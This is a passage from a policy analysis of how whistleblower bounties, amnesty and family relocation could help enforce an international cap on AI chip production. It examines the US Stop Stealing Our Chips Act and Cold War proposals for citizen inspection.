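Even moving an informant's family abroad first may not keep the informant safe. In 2023 the Russian pilot Maxim Kuzminov flew a military helicopter to Ukraine, which reportedly paid him about $500,000. Ukrainian officials said they had already brought his family out of Russia, according to The Irish Times' *Spain shooting* (2024). Six months later, gunmen shot him dead in Spain. Russia may not treat an engineer who reports a fab as harshly as a pilot who defects in wartime, and other states may be more restrained, but a bounty cannot guarantee either.

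Loyalty may be the hardest obstacle for a bounty to overcome, since an engineer who thinks the extra chips protect the country may regard any payment as a bribe. But Pasechnik's loyalty depended partly on his belief that the United States had a similar program, and weakened when he stopped believing this. An inspecting body might therefore gain more informants by publishing convincing evidence that rival countries are respecting the cap than by raising its bounty.

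## Designs proposed for chips and for AI agreements

The most detailed plan for paying chip informants is the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill in the US Congress. It would give BIS, the American export-control agency, a bounty program modeled on the SEC's. Proposals for international AI agreements deal much less with money and more with how an informant could talk to inspectors safely.

### What the bill would offer an informant

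The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, as the U.S. Senate passed it on May 20, 2026, would let people of any nationality report violations, except federal employees doing their jobs and individuals on certain American blacklists. If a report led to a fine, the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, could pay the informant 10 to 30 percent of the money it collected.

According to IAPS's *Issue Brief* on the bill, BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction. Applied Materials shipped about $126 million of equipment to SMIC, so the largest possible fine for a case of that size would be $252 million. An informant would then receive $25 million to $76 million.

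In some respects the bill would suit foreign engineers better than the SEC's rules do. It doesn't exclude people who work for foreign governments, so staff at a state-owned fab could qualify. An employee of a blacklisted company could also qualify if they were not personally on a list. The bill denies awards for information obtained through a federal or state crime, so an engineer who broke only Chinese secrecy law would apparently remain eligible.

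Compliance staff and internal auditors would face the same 120-day wait as under the SEC's rules, unless they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation. Falsifying a fab's figures might well count as obstruction.

Informants could report anonymously, with or without a lawyer, though the department could ask for their names before paying them. Officials would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if it was, to open an investigation. They would have to protect the informant's identity but could share it with foreign police after getting whatever assurances of secrecy they considered appropriate. An engineer reporting a violation ordered by their own government would want a firmer guarantee of secrecy.

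An employee who suffered retaliation could sue in an American court for reinstatement and double back pay. The bill doesn't say that this protection applies abroad, so a foreign engineer could lose for the same reason Liu Meng-Lin did.

The U.S. House version of the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, as Representative Thomas Kean introduced it, differs in several ways that matter to informants.

| | Senate text, as passed | House text, as introduced |
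| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine needed for an award | Any amount | More than $1 million |
| Payment to a qualifying informant | Optional | Mandatory |
| Sworn statement | Required for an award | Not required |
| Money the fund keeps at year's end | Enough for outstanding awards | $100 million, or enough for pending awards if that is more |
| Employees who have complained only to their employer | Protection uncertain | Protected |

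The $1 million threshold would exclude small cases. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so diverting them could bring a fine of $1 million at most, just too little to qualify for an award under the House text. The Senate text would allow an award of up to $300,000 in that case. A threshold saves officials from handling many minor claims, but people who report a smuggler's first small shipment may be the most useful informants.

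Mandatory payment seems more important than the threshold, because informants must take their risks before officials decide.

### The fund behind the awards

Both texts would put fines from cases that informants made possible into a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund. The fund would pay for the awards and for reviewing tips. BIS could spend money from the fund on general enforcement once all outstanding awards had been paid. The Senate text would send any money left at the end of the year to the Treasury.

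IAPS warns that this arrangement could tempt BIS to seek unjust penalties to raise money, so it would limit the fund to paying awards and the program's basic costs. The temptation could be considerable, since a fine of $252 million would leave at least $176 million after the award, nearly as much as BIS's fiscal 2025 budget of $191 million. On the other hand, BIS has few investigators, and a bounty achieves little if they don't have time to check the tips.

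Large fines are rare. Since fiscal 2011, annual export penalties have ranged from $2.4 million to more than $1 billion, with a median of $29 million. Even if informants had prompted every case in a median year, their awards would have totaled less than $9 million.

### From April 2025 to December 2026

Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the bill in April 2025. That July, a Senate panel backed a request for the Commerce Department to outline a whistleblower program, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025). Kean introduced the House version late that year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text 43 to 1 on April 22, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

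The Congressional Record's *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* shows that senators agreed unanimously to take the bill from the Banking Committee, which had not yet reported it, and consider a new text by Rounds. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, describes the vote to pass the bill as unanimous too.

The bill still needed House approval. Congress passes a defense bill every year, and sponsors of smaller bills often try to attach them to it. On June 18, Kean filed *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), apparently to add the bounty, with its $1 million threshold, to the House's defense bill. The House passed its defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), but the final version also needed the Senate's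 agreement.

Campaigners for tighter chip controls prioritized other measures. FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026) lists five bills that a coalition wanted in the defense bill, and the bounty is not among them. FAI's August letter, *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), lists three bills and also omits the bounty.

On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the same three bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The bills would restrict chip sales to China, require location tracking or inventory monitoring of exported AI chips, and tighten controls on chipmaking machines. As of December 5, the bounty was not law, but it could still be in the final defense bill, which Congress had not released. If Congress doesn't enact the bounty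 before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Why the bill would not cover a cap

The bill pays for reports of violations of American export control law. A Taiwanese fab that made 6,000 chips above an international cap and sold them in Taiwan might not break that law, and an American fab that sold its extra chips at home wouldn't either. A report about a covert Chinese fab could qualify if the fab had obtained restricted machines illegally, but the award would depend on the machines, not the number of chips.

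The United States could narrow this gap without a new bounty law. The bill covers breaches of any license that BIS issues under the export control act. If BIS made a fab's quota a condition of its licenses for American machines, production above the quota would violate the license, and an employee who reported it could claim an award. This would be quick to set up and would reach many foreign fabs, because most of them depend on American equipment. But one party to the agreement would then judge everyone's compliance. China would be unlikely to accept American officials paying its engineers to report its fabs, and American chipmakers would want someone other than those officials to monitor their own plants.

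### Citizens as inspectors

The idea that ordinary people could enforce an arms agreement dates from the early Cold War. In 1958, Seymour Melman, a professor of industrial engineering at Columbia University, edited *Inspection for Disarmament*, a study of how a country might hide weapons production and how inspectors could find it. It proposed "inspection by the people," in which citizens would report secret weapons work to an international body. The study included a poll in several countries, and many respondents said they would report violations even by their own country, though they risked nothing by telling a pollster so.

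The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American atomic bomb project, argued in the same period that governments could ask their own scientists and engineers to report violations. Such an appeal would make cheating harder even if few people answered it. A government that had publicly called reporting a patriotic duty would have to tell everyone it recruited for a secret program that the appeal did not apply to them, and they would then know the program was illegal.

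Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project in 1944 and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, developed the idea in the 1990s as part of what he called societal verification. He wanted a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons to require every member to pass laws giving citizens the right and duty to report violations to an international authority. Rotblat also campaigned for the release of Mordechai Vanunu, who was imprisoned for revealing details of Israel's nuclear weapons program.

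A law of this kind could help more with chips than with bombs by settling the status of the secrecy agreements that almost every fab employee signs. But it would help less with reports from people outside fabs, because hardly any of them could tell an undeclared AI chip from a declared one, whereas a citizen who found a hidden warhead would know that it was illegal. A government that ordered covert production could also ignore the law or charge the informant with something else, though repealing the law would at least warn the other members.

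### Proposals for AI agreements

Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on verifying AI agreements, suggest that staff make routine visits to a building that the inspecting body has secured. If everyone goes, a whistleblower can meet inspectors there without attracting suspicion.

Monthly interviews would take little time at a declared fab. If 3,000 employees each spent 20 minutes a month with an interviewer, the fab would lose 1,000 hours of work a month, and the interviews would occupy about seven full-time interviewers. Most conversations would be dull, as intended. Managers would object that the interviewers might learn the fab's production methods.

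The host state could still defeat the plan by bugging the building, coaching employees before their visits or questioning them afterwards. It could also keep the people who knew about covert production off the staff list, and workers at an undeclared fab would never visit. The visits would therefore work best where a firm was hiding production from its government as well as from inspectors.

Baker and colleagues also doubt that incentives would overcome strict compartmentalization, in which each person learns only what their own task requires. A larger bounty can persuade someone who knows about a violation to report it, but it can't prompt a report from the hundreds who handle the wafers without knowing about the violation. Published quotas and routine interviews could help a little, because an interviewer might combine seemingly harmless facts from several people. For example, one technician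 may have worked an extra night shift that is missing from another's production schedule.

In their 2025 paper on verification mechanisms, Scher and Thiergart propose guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers. Asylum addresses a danger that money can't remove, provided that the informant can leave the country.

Beri and Baker's case studies suggest that an AI whistleblower office should appeal to conscience at least as much as to money, protect informants against retaliation, and show that it acts on reports. An inspecting body could publish how many reports it receives, how many it investigates and how long the investigations take, without describing any case. This would cost almost nothing, but in the body's first years the numbers might be too small to reassure anyone, or small enough to help a fab identify an informant.

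None of these proposals sets out full rules for a chip cap. Whoever drafts those rules will have to decide what to promise firms, what to pay employees and how to protect both.

### Who grants amnesty, and who honors it

The inspecting body could grant amnesty on its own authority. This would let it act quickly, without negotiating with prosecutors, but it could waive only its own fines. A memory supplier would be unlikely to confess if its government could then use the confession to prosecute it.

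If each member state granted its own amnesty, firms would have more secure legal protection at home. But each country would also have its own queue of applicants, as in cartel cases, so a government could grant amnesty to a domestic fab it favored the day after an honest supplier had applied in another country.

A single queue run by the inspecting body seems better. That body would issue markers, and every member would pass a law obliging its prosecutors to honor them. Governments would dislike giving an international body this power over their prosecutors, so the promise of leniency should probably cover only the extra production, false declarations about it, and any breach of secrecy involved in the confession, and not bribery or violence. An outside tribunal could decide whether a firm had broken its side of the agreement.

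Which countries join matters more than how many. A firm needs protection where it has factories, staff, customers and money, which for most of the supply chain means Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and China. Taiwan is a particular difficulty because most governments don't recognize it as a state, and it can rarely join treaties. An agreement without Taiwan would leave TSMC's engineers and managers there under existing laws. Taiwan might join under another name, as it did when it entered the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory.

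A single queue would help foreign suppliers even where the host state had ordered the chips.

### Whether a firm acting alone qualifies

An authority could refuse amnesty to firms that acted alone, because a fab that was allowed to keep its profits might plan to break the cap and then confess. But a fab that regretted a breach would then have no reason to admit it.

The alternative is to let lone firms apply if they surrender both the profit and the chips. This would cost a fab that had made 6,000 chips and stopped almost $190 million, slightly less than the $200 million expected fine in the earlier example, so it would confess, but a fab still profiting from covert production would not.

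An amnesty that brings in only finished violations has a modest benefit, but inspectors would at least recover the chips, whereas a competition authority cannot undo prices charged in the past. Inspectors could not take back anything already computed with the chips. On balance, a firm that acted alone should qualify, because it cannot exploit an amnesty that takes away its whole profit.

### Paying when nobody collects a fine

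The bill in Congress pays informants only from money the government collects. IAPS considers this an advantage because nobody can profit by staging a violation if the reward comes out of the wrongdoer's own penalty. The rule also costs governments little. Under a chip cap, however, informants would receive nothing for exposing the fabs that a host state protects.

The inspecting body could instead pay the bounty once it has proved a violation, whether or not it collects the fine. In the earlier example, inspectors collected the fine in only half of the cases they proved, so payment on proof would double the engineer's chance of receiving the bounty from 21 to 42 percent. A $5 million bounty paid on proof would be worth as much to the engineer as a $10 million bounty paid only after collection.

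Member governments could fund the bounties directly, though any of them could stop paying when a report embarrassed it. A levy on declared chips would be a steadier source. If the cap allowed five million chips a year, a levy of $10 each would raise $50 million, enough for ten bounties of $5 million, and would add about 0.03 percent to the price of an H100. Chipmakers that obeyed the cap would be paying to expose those that didn't, but they would also benefit the most commercially.

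### A fixed sum or a share

A fixed bounty is easy to advertise, and an engineer would know in advance how much a report could earn. The inspecting body could also predict its costs. But if it paid $5 million for any proven breach, an employee could secretly run one extra wafer, worth about $1.5 million in finished accelerators, and have a friend report it to collect the bounty.

Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine gives them more for exposing bigger violations, without a separate scale of rewards. But the fine may depend more on diplomacy than on the violation. Governments might settle a dispute over an illegal fab by agreeing to close it without a fine, which would leave the whistleblower with no reward.

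Paying per undeclared chip would tie the reward to the size of the breach without relying on a fine. At $600 a chip, an informant would earn $3.6 million for exposing the batch of 6,000 but less than $30,000 for a single wafer of 48, too little to make staging a one-wafer breach worthwhile. If the fund pays on proof, $3.6 million is just enough to outweigh the engineer's $1.5 million in expected costs. A cap of perhaps $30 million would protect the fund in a case as large as Huawei's order from TSMC.

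Like a share of the fine, this method gives informants a reason to delay reporting, so it would need a cutoff date for counting chips. Inspectors may also prove that a hidden fab exists without learning how many chips it made. A fixed award would suit that situation better, and there is little risk that someone would build a fab just to claim it.

### Employees who took part

The employees with the best evidence, such as whoever altered the production records, are often guilty themselves. Excluding everyone who took part from bounties would look fair and would stop people from profiting from their own offence, but most of the remaining witnesses would have only suspicions.

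The SEC pays whistleblowers who took part in the wrongdoing but offers them no immunity. For chips, it would make sense to separate decisions about immunity and payment more clearly. Staff who followed orders could receive both immunity and the full bounty. Managers who planned the breach could receive immunity and help with moving abroad, but no bounty. They might still come forward if they expected to be blamed when the scheme collapsed.

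A manager might claim to have been following orders, and in a state-run program that might be true. The inspecting body would have to judge the claim from incomplete records. If it ruled harshly too often, other managers would stay silent, so it should probably give applicants the benefit of the doubt on immunity and be stricter about paying rewards.

### Proof before payment

Paying a bounty only after a final ruling protects the fund against fraud, but an engineer who has fled may wait years for the money, and a host state could delay the ruling by keeping inspectors out. Paying for any plausible tip would avoid the delay but encourage people to submit forged evidence.

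The inspecting body could pay the bounty in three parts. It might pay a tenth once independent evidence supported the report, for example if the serial numbers in a test log matched chips bought on the open market. It could pay half after inspectors confirmed the breach on site, and the rest after a final decision. An engineer due $3.6 million would get $360,000 in the first payment, enough to live on for several years.

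If the host state refuses entry, members could agree to pay the informant's living costs but withhold the bounty until there is other evidence. This would be safer than treating refusal as proof. That rule would stop the state from blocking the reward, but some governments would refuse on principle, and a rival's agent could then earn money by accusing any building that its owner wouldn't open. Informants should also have to swear that their reports are true, as the Senate's text requires, although a penalty for perjury would do little to deter someone whom no court can reach.

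### Trade secrets

Chipmakers will resist any program that encourages staff to hand documents to outsiders. Their concern is legitimate, because engineers have stolen process secrets for competitors, and a foreign intelligence service could use an inspecting body as cover.

One answer is to limit what informants may hand over. Inspectors need wafer counts, lot numbers, test totals and locations, but have little use for the chemical recipe of an etching step. Members could exempt only the information inspectors need from their secrecy laws. Taiwan and South Korea would find this easier to accept than a general exemption. But a test log often contains counts and process data on the same page. An engineer who has to edit the log before sending it will take longer, leave more traces and perhaps remove something that proves the log is genuine.

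American law is broader, and since 2016 it has protected people who confidentially give a trade secret to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime. A cap agreement could protect disclosures to the inspecting body in the same way, then require the body's staff to remove process data before anyone else saw the file. The body would have to hire examiners with no ties to competing chipmakers and ban them from joining one for some years. A single leak from its offices could end the chipmakers' cooperation, so it should let informants describe documents in the secured building where possible, and copy the documents only during an inspection.

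### Moving families

Where prison is likely, helping informants to leave would probably do more than a larger bounty. If the inspecting body separately guaranteed the engineer $1 million for the lost career, only $500,000 of expected costs would remain. A bounty paid on proof could cover that with about $1.2 million instead of $3.6 million.

Guarantees also attract people who mainly want to emigrate. Suppose the body moved 20 families a year at $1.3 million each, including compensation for the lost career, and half of the reports were wrong. It would spend $26 million a year, $13 million of it on families whose reports were wrong. That may be tolerable for an agreement meant to prevent a military imbalance, but receiving countries might object to admitting those engineers. They could grant temporary visas first and permanent residence after inspectors had confirmed the report.

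Moving a witness's family before the report protects it best, but a sudden departure can alert the fab. Waiting until afterwards gives the host state time to stop the family at the border. Members could promise in the agreement not to prevent witnesses and their close relatives from leaving. A government that had ordered covert production could break that promise too. But if an engineer's family had already given the inspecting body their names, stopping them at the airport would be a visible breach, and other governments could respond to it before anyone had counted the chips.
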